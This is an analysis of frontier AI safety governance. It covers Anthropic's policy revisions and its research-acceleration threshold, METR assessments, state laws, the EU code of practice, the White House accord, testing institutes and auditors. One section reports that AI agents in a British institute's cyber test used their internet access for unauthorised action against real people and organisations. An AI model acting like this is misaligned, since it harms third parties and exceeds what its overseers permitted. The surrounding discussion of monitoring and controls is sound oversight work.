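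METR also ran a wider study with access to internal data and staff. Most of the team concluded that by October, Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The main analysis of benchmark scores gave a factor of 1.9 (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), but other assumptions about task difficulty gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, read the published version and concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

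On 10 November, Anthropic announced in an amended share-offering document that it had met the threshold. It based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". A day earlier, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the announcement covered the company's research as a whole, not just that model.

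Counting expected acceleration is sensible, because benchmark scores show that progress has sped up only after the research behind them is finished. Anthropic admitted in its 2 November filing that it had noticed a past acceleration only after it happened. But outsiders cannot check unpublished forecasts. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. The redactions covered forecasts for future models. Anthropic did not say in its filing which models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when.

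Crossing the threshold doesn't oblige Anthropic to stop anything. It plans to record all its critical AI development work and have AI search the records for security threats and suspicious behaviour by staff or models. It also plans ambitious security research, systematic tests of its models' aims, and internal attempts to defeat its safeguards that find more weaknesses than outside bug bounty participants do. Anthropic can still pause, as it clarified in April, but that decision is now left to its managers rather than fixed in advance.

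### What the companies agreed on without a committee

OpenAI and Google DeepMind define their thresholds differently. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" level if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and "Critical" if it creates a kind of threat with no ready precedent. Google DeepMind identifies the main ways a model could lead to severe harm and sets each "Critical Capability Level" at the minimum abilities a model would need for one of them. OpenAI's internal safety advisory group approves the scenarios behind its thresholds, and Google DeepMind writes and revises its own levels, so neither company needs an outsider's consent to change its thresholds.

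Both companies fix the starting point for some comparisons. To judge how much a model helps with biological weapons, OpenAI compares it with the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind uses a world without generative AI. A fixed starting point keeps small increases from adding up unnoticed, much as European railway law limits a gradual decline in safety.

METR surveyed twelve companies' policies in December 2025 and counted how many contained each provision:

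| Provision | Policies (of 12) |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on deployed models | 12 |
| Internal or external accountability | 12 |
| Updating the policy | 12 |
| Security for model weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| When or how often to test | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Tests that bring out a model's full abilities | 7 |

All the surveyed companies planned for changes to their policies, but only eight, or two thirds, stated when they would stop developing a model. Anthropic was still one of the eight because the survey used version 2.2 of its policy.

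This agreement formed without a standards committee, but it wasn't spontaneous. METR had introduced the idea of such policies in 2023, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write them. Later companies could also borrow from Anthropic's text, much as reactor applicants had learned from what the AEC asked of the applicant before them.

The companies converged more on the format of their policies than on the reasons for what the policies contain. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) found that company policies often don't state why a threshold is set where it is or how a test result translates into a level of risk. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) turns common practice and the new legal requirements into a template that any developer can copy. The template includes a light round of tests each time effective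 computing power doubles, but it leaves a placeholder for the developer to add the reason for the chosen testing points. METR does not present the template as a recommendation, but it carries the same risk of mindless compliance as the proposed templates for medical devices.

### Immature rules, or rules loosened when they began to bind?

Anthropic's history supports the view that its thresholds were immature and that it was right to revise them. The first tests did not measure what the policy required, and measurement is still inadequate. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities. The NRC kept its emergency cooling rule for 14 years despite growing evidence that the rule's method was wrong. A company that can rewrite its own policy in months avoids that delay.

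But Anthropic could have responded to bad measurements by replacing its ambiguous tests and keeping its promise to pause. It dropped the promise mostly because of competitors, governments and the difficulty of the safeguards, which would be reasons to drop it even if the tests were perfect. Anthropic could fairly argue that promising to wait for security that nobody can build amounts to promising to stop indefinitely, though critics might answer that the promise was meant to require that.

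The timing also looks bad. Anthropic relaxed its security standard in the month it first applied, and dropped the lower research threshold two weeks after admitting that it could barely rule out that a model had crossed it. Its replacement requires a model that can do the work of the whole research staff, or a doubling in the rate of progress. In Anthropic's defence, it now publishes an argument about misalignment without waiting for a model to cross a research threshold, and in March 2025 it added a threshold for models that could help state weapons programmes. Overall, Anthropic has relaxed several of its duties to act while tightening its duties to disclose. Mowshowitz was at first sceptical of the risk reports, but in *Anthropic Risk Report* he credits Anthropic with revealing a lot that it did not have to, some of it alarming.

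Internal records could help settle the question. If staff drafted the security change and the February revision well before any model came close to the thresholds, convenience is a less likely motive. Independent investigators could compare the dates of the drafts with the dates of the test results, but only if Anthropic shared both sets of dates.

Anthropic has now met its research threshold. If it raises that threshold in the next revision without publishing better measurements, that would suggest that it loosens rules when they become burdensome. Delaying a valuable model because its new monitoring isn't ready would suggest that the revised policy still constrains the company.

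Anthropic has also promised to follow the recommendations it makes for the industry where it is confident that the other relevant developers are doing the same. If its rivals accepted those recommendations in a way it could verify and Anthropic still refused to follow them, competition could no longer explain why it gave up the promise to pause.

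## Who is writing safety standards for frontier AI, and what gives them force?

Anthropic could withdraw its promise to pause because no outsider had to agree. Several governments now want more say over what AI companies promise, but none has written a detailed technical standard for frontier models. American states and the European Union require companies to explain how they manage serious risks, but mostly let the companies decide what those explanations contain. The White House has a voluntary agreement with six companies, and government testing institutes publish advice that nobody has to follow.

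### American state laws: a company's promises become its rules

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, places its main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Each must publish a framework explaining how it tests for catastrophic risks, chooses safeguards, protects its model weights and responds to incidents. The law does not specify any tests or an acceptable level of risk. Developers must explain how they take account of national and international standards and industry consensus on good practice, so a developer could in principle reject a standard and explain why.

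The developer must also comply with the framework it publishes, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. Voluntary advice can therefore become binding on a company that writes it into its framework. If an institute recommends that developers repeat their cyber tests every three months, and a company commits to this in its framework, a late test breaks the law. The NRC's optional guides bound reactor owners in much the same way once the owners had committed to them. The Californian commitment is easier to escape, though, because a company can change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

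This arrangement rewards companies for promising less. If two companies both test every four months, the one that promised to test every three months is in breach, while the one that promised every six is not. Anthropic had other reasons for doubling its testing interval after it narrowly missed a deadline, but the threat of a fine would have added another. A recognised standard would reduce the problem, because a company that promised less than the standard would at least have to explain the gap in public.

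According to Singer and colleagues, legislators who act before they have enough evidence may entrench policies that don't work, but waiting for it may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is supposed to ease this dilemma by producing evidence, with companies designing their own practices and disclosing their reasoning, and government bodies checking the companies' claims. Singer and colleagues support this approach, but expect California's first decisions to shape how the state manages risk for years. Those decisions include how detailed a framework has to be and which companies the law should cover.

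The law's threshold of 10²⁶ training operations could become outdated as training methods improve. In Anthropic's example of a normal year, they become three times as efficient. At that rate, a developer could match a model trained with 10²⁶ operations by using about 3.3 × 10²⁵ a year later, and 1.1 × 10²⁵ the year after that. A company that had trained only these models that use less computation would fall outside the law. California's technology department must review the law's definitions every year and can recommend changes, but only the legislature can make them.

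New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that take effect at the start of 2027. New York's RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, according to the news site The Paypers, whereas California generally allows 15 days. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes Illinois's SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

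### Europe: a code of practice in place of a standard

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, such as large-scale cyberattacks. The EU usually uses harmonised standards to turn such broad duties into specific requirements. European standards bodies write these at the Commission's request, and regulators presume that a company following one complies with the part of the law that the standard covers.

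Frontier models do not have such a standard yet. The Commission's 2023 request to two of the standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, covered high-risk uses of AI, such as software for hiring or credit decisions. Those standards were due in April 2025, but in October of that year the two bodies adopted exceptional measures to get the main ones ready by the end of 2026. A month later, the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, largely because the standards were late.

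For general-purpose models, the Act provides a code of practice as a stopgap. Thirteen independent experts drafted it with input from more than 1,000 participants, and the Commission published it in July 2025. The safety chapter mostly sets out a procedure. A company that signs must examine four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It must also decide in advance how much risk it will accept, and send the EU's AI Office a report justifying the model's release. That report is close to a safety case, because the company chooses the acceptable risk and most of the evidence and then has to defend both. The company may do less work on a model if it can show that the model is at least as safe as one already assessed in full, much as a railway company can rely on a reference system.

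Signing the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary, and Meta refused. A company that signs can use the code to show that it complies with the AI Act, but does not get the presumption of conformity that comes with a harmonised standard. A company that doesn't sign has to show compliance in some other way, and the Commission has told such companies to expect more requests for information. Part of the pressure to follow the code therefore comes from the extra work of showing compliance another way. Since August 2026, the Commission has also had the power to fine companies that breach the Act up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

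### The White House accord

The American federal government has chosen to persuade AI companies rather than regulate them, a preference the vice president has praised, according to Robles (2026), *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes an industry accord dated 29 September 2026 as voluntary but "morally binding", with four layers: technical controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and oversight by company boards. In The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026), Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, calls it a start that the whole industry could agree on.

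At first the accord had no deadlines. The companies and the administration's AI task force set some on 3 December, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists:

| Deadline | What each company has promised |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own safety-monitoring team |
| 31 December 2026 | Appoint an auditor from outside the company |
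| 31 December 2026 | Say how and when it will introduce technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have independent board members meet to check that it is keeping to the accord |

According to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the controls are to "monitor the alignment of models around critical areas" and keep models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. The statement doesn't specify what the controls will consist of, or make clear whether the six companies will share one set of minimum standards or each write their own. Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the Federal Communications Commission, had already objected that the accord lets companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight (Wheeler (2026), in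 *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*).

The companies gave themselves just over eight weeks to write the standards, and monitoring is difficult to standardise in that time. The day before the meeting, the UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) warned that many monitoring techniques are new and their limits are poorly understood. A company could reasonably set some requirements by January, such as who must respond to an alert and how quickly. But if it declared a particular monitoring method sufficient, it would be codifying something researchers don't yet know how to evaluate.

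A company that misses a deadline faces no legal penalty, although a public date makes the failure easy to see. The accord also leaves room for later federal legislation. If Congress took up the subject, the companies' internal standards would be an obvious starting point, so the January documents could matter more than one might expect of voluntary standards.

### From one incident to a shared practice

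Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models for dangerous abilities, often before their release. In August 2026 it reported that AI agents in one of its cyber tests had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the testers had given the agents internet access because a real attacker would have it. In a small number of runs, the agents used that access against real systems.

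The institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests and promised three changes before resuming them. It would control internet access more tightly, monitor the tests while they ran, and reassess how it designed the tests and their environments. Several of its teams worked on the changes with support from the National Cyber Security Centre. On 1 October it announced that it had made all three and could resume most testing, though more work remained. It published the details partly to help others who run similar tests.

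Other organisations had also had incidents, and some adopted related controls within weeks, without any committee having met. 1430 KASI's *Anthropic Halts Internet Access Amid AI Model Issues* (2026), a brief AI-assisted item on a radio station's website, reported on 12 October that Anthropic was restricting internet access in its internal evaluations. On 23 October, OpenAI said it would no longer let frontier models reach the internet during training (Campbell, 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*). In the lift example, this is the stage when a second and third builder adopt the tenfold margin.

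The three controls differ, however, so a committee could not simply write down what everyone was doing. OpenAI cut off internet access during training, whereas the two others restricted it during tests. A complete ban might suit training but make some tests misleading. In a test of what a model could do for an attacker with internet access, a model that cannot look up a published software flaw may appear less dangerous than it is. A standard for cyber tests would probably have to allow some access, perhaps to an imitation of the internet or to a short list of approved sites, with a person or software monitoring it. Until testers have compared these arrangements, there isn't much settled practice to codify beyond the duty to control and monitor access.

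AISI's plan for technical best practice followed on 12 October. AISI presented it as part of the prime minister's commitment of 22 September to work towards principles and standards for the most capable systems. The institute argued that AI progress had outpaced several of developers' practices for managing risk, and that some risks now appear during development, before anyone decides whether to release a model. The York safety engineers accused AI safety cases of neglecting this period. AISI intends to work with developers and its American counterpart, which the Trump administration has renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

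The institute cannot impose requirements. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, point out that it has no legal power to make a company share a model and depends on the companies' goodwill. This could affect its recommendations, since a company that disliked an expensive one could be slower to share its next model. *Guardrails for growth*, the parliamentary report on gaps in British AI regulation, does not bind the government either, though ministers normally reply within two months.

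### What the testing institutes have agreed on

The AI Security Institute (AISI) also belongs to an international network of government institutes, whose ten members include the United States, the European Union, Japan and Kenya. The network completed its first guidance document in July 2026, when it met with industry leaders and civil society organisations in Seoul, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guidance is for outside evaluators who run existing tests and grade the answers by computer.

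Most of its advice is about measurement. Evaluators should define what they want to measure before they start, and check whether a test has become so easy that it no longer distinguishes between the best models. They should consider whether a model saw the questions during training, and compare automatic grading with human judgement on a sample of answers. If they revise the prompts to get better results, they should record each change and its effect. Much of this builds on guidance from NIST, the American agency that wrote the old password rules.

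The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) leaves out most of the evidence that a safety case for a frontier model needs. It doesn't cover tests of safeguards, of how a model is inclined to behave, or of how much it helps a human user. It also excludes tests of AI agents, although many of the same practices apply to them. Nor does it cover how to interpret results, so an evaluator could follow every recommendation and still have no agreed way to decide whether a model that scores 70 percent is safe to release.

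Even within its scope, the guidance lets evaluators choose how to prompt the models. Using the same prompts for every model makes the scores easier to compare, while adapting the prompts to each model gives a better idea of what it can do. Suppose a developer's policy requires safeguards for any model that scores above 60 percent. If a model scored 45 percent with the common prompts and 70 percent with prompts adapted to it, two evaluators who had both followed the guidance could disagree about whether it needed safeguards. The guidance tells evaluators to choose according to the purpose of the test, which would favour the adapted prompts here, but whoever writes the threshold should specify the method along with the number.

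This guidance is voluntary, but it could gain force through the European code, which requires evaluations to be reproducible and valid, both as tests and as evidence about real use. A company that has to convince the AI Office that its evaluations meet this requirement would find it convenient to cite a method that ten governments' institutes have endorsed. If enough companies did so, the AI Office might ask the others why they had not.

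### Auditors without agreed criteria

An auditor checks what a company has done against some criterion. Accountants have detailed accounting standards, but the auditors of frontier AI companies mostly have no equivalent. Under the White House accord, each company is to hire its auditor a month before its own minimum standards are due. Stan also notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

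Auditors could check whether a company follows its own framework. This would catch failures such as the eleven months when Anthropic's classifiers did not cover some contractors' traffic. But such an audit cannot show that the framework is adequate, and it is easiest to pass if the framework promises little. If Illinois's auditors work mainly this way, they may miss inadequate promises.

ISO 42001, the international standard for managing AI, gives auditors the same requirements to check at every company. Since 2025, a companion standard has set requirements for the bodies that certify companies against ISO 42001. ISO 42001 covers a company's management system, so a certificate shows that the company assigns responsibilities, assesses risks and reviews its own performance, but a company could do all this conscientiously and still misjudge a model.

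An auditor could also judge the safety argument itself, as British nuclear inspectors do. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports come closest to this, and in them METR found weaknesses in the evidence that a checklist would have missed. These audits require scarce experts and access to confidential records. The European code already allows for the shortage of experts. It requires independent outside evaluations for many models, but excuses a company that has looked for a qualified evaluator without finding one.

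Government testers have had a similar problem. When the American centre agreed to evaluate companies' models on a voluntary basis, Cybersecurity Dive reported that it was unclear which testing standards the centre would use, and that outcomes such as "trustworthy" and "secure" could be hard to establish. The international guidance has since settled part of how to run a test, but not what result a model must achieve.

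### Who drafts the text, and who can change it

The people who draft a standard also decide whose methods count as normal, and the current efforts differ widely in who takes part.

| Text | Who drafts the detail | How it changes | What happens to a company that ignores it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frameworks under state law | Each company | The company revises its framework; legislators revise the duties | Fines, up to $1 million per violation in California |
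| EU code of practice | Independent experts, with industry and other participants | The AI Office organises a review | It must show compliance in another way |
| White House accord | The companies, in talks with the task force | By agreement | No legal penalty |
| AISI's best practice | AISI, with developers and other governments | AISI can publish a new version | No legal penalty |
| International evaluation guidance | Ten members' institutes | The members publish a new version | No legal penalty |
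| ISO and European standards | Committees of national experts | The committee agrees on a new text | It may lose a certificate or, in Europe, the presumption that it complies |

Developers have a large part in nearly all of these standards efforts. Some of this is unavoidable, because they have most of the relevant experience. They also run the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Its report *Frontier Capability Assessments* describes how companies test for dangerous abilities, and calls itself a snapshot of a fast-moving field. But SB 53 requires companies to explain how they use "industry-consensus best practices", and a report like this is a natural place to look for that consensus. A description of what large companies currently do could so become the standard they are expected to meet.

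Experts also move between organizations. One writer of the Carnegie report on California's law has since joined Anthropic, and another has joined the state's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports. An adviser on the report is now at OpenAI. Such moves are common in a small field and do not show that anyone's advice was biased, but a committee may have trouble finding members who know the technology and have no ties to the companies.

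Some important developers are missing from these efforts. By December 2025, METR had found safety policies from twelve of the twenty companies that had promised to write one. Only six of the twelve take part in the White House accord, counting xAI, which now belongs to SpaceX; Microsoft and Amazon do not. None of the twelve is Chinese. China has set up its own safety institute, according to CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*, but is not a member of the international network. CEPA also reports that a United Nations scientific panel has published separate principles and standards. A standard that covers only some of the leading developers doesn't remove the competitive pressure that Anthropic gave as a reason for dropping its promise to pause.

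Established companies can gain from standards even when compliance is expensive, because much of the cost does not depend on a company's size. If audits, monitoring staff and documentation cost $20 million a year, that is 0.04 percent of revenue for a company that earns $50 billion and 4 percent for one that earns $500 million. The American state laws limit this effect by exempting smaller developers from their heaviest duties. The exemption does not help a growing company if the standard assumes methods that only the largest can afford, such as repeating expensive evaluations many times. The international guidance leaves open whether cheaper versions of a test count as good practice.

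The large companies also have a reason to want a single national standard, because they will soon have to follow three state laws with different deadlines for reporting the same incident. American boiler makers had the same reason to want the ASME code, which most states later adopted, so a standard that suits manufacturers can still be useful. But boiler users and government agencies also helped to write that code, while the December meeting on the accord's deadlines was between the six companies and the administration's task force.
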